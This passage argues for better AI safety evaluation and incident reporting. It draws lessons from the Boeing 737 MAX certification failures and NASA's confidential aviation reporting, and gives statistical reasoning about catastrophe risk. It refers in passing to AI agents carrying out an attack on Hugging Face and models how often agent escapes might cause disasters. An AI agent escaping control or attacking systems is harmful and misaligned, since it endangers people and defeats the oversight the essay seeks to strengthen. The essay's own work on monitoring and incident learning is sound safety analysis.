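The US aviation regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made one of the aircraft's automatic control systems more powerful during development. The system contributed to a crash in October 2018 that killed 189 people. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157. Countries then grounded it. The crashes led Congress to correct the chain of evaluators by changing the certification rules in 2020, but only after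 346 people had died.

The first AI catastrophe could kill so many people that evaluators can't wait until then to find their mistakes. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety. Ten such years would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of catastrophe as high as 26 per cent a year. Showing that the chance was below one in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 catastrophe-free years, even if AI systems stayed the same throughout.

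Near misses provide evidence before an accident happens. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days. Someone who nearly landed on the wrong runway because of a confusing sign therefore has a reason to report it.

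California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Regulators could learn more from each incident by checking which evaluators had assessed the system and whether those evaluators had ruled out that kind of failure. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack focused on what the agents did. A second review could examine earlier assessments of the same models, so that evaluators whose tests missed the danger would know which tests to change.

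Suppose one in 50 serious escapes by AI agents would lead to a disaster. Ten escapes a year would mean about an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster, and five would mean about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true ratio, but if it stays roughly constant, fewer escapes would mean that safety was improving. But if AI systems become more capable, each escape may become more dangerous.

A fall in the number of reports could also mean that people have stopped reporting. Developers can test for this by staging harmless incidents without telling the staff who are supposed to notice them. If the staff report 30 of 50 staged incidents, they are probably missing about two in five real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to spot. Twelve reports of real incidents would then suggest that about 20 had happened.
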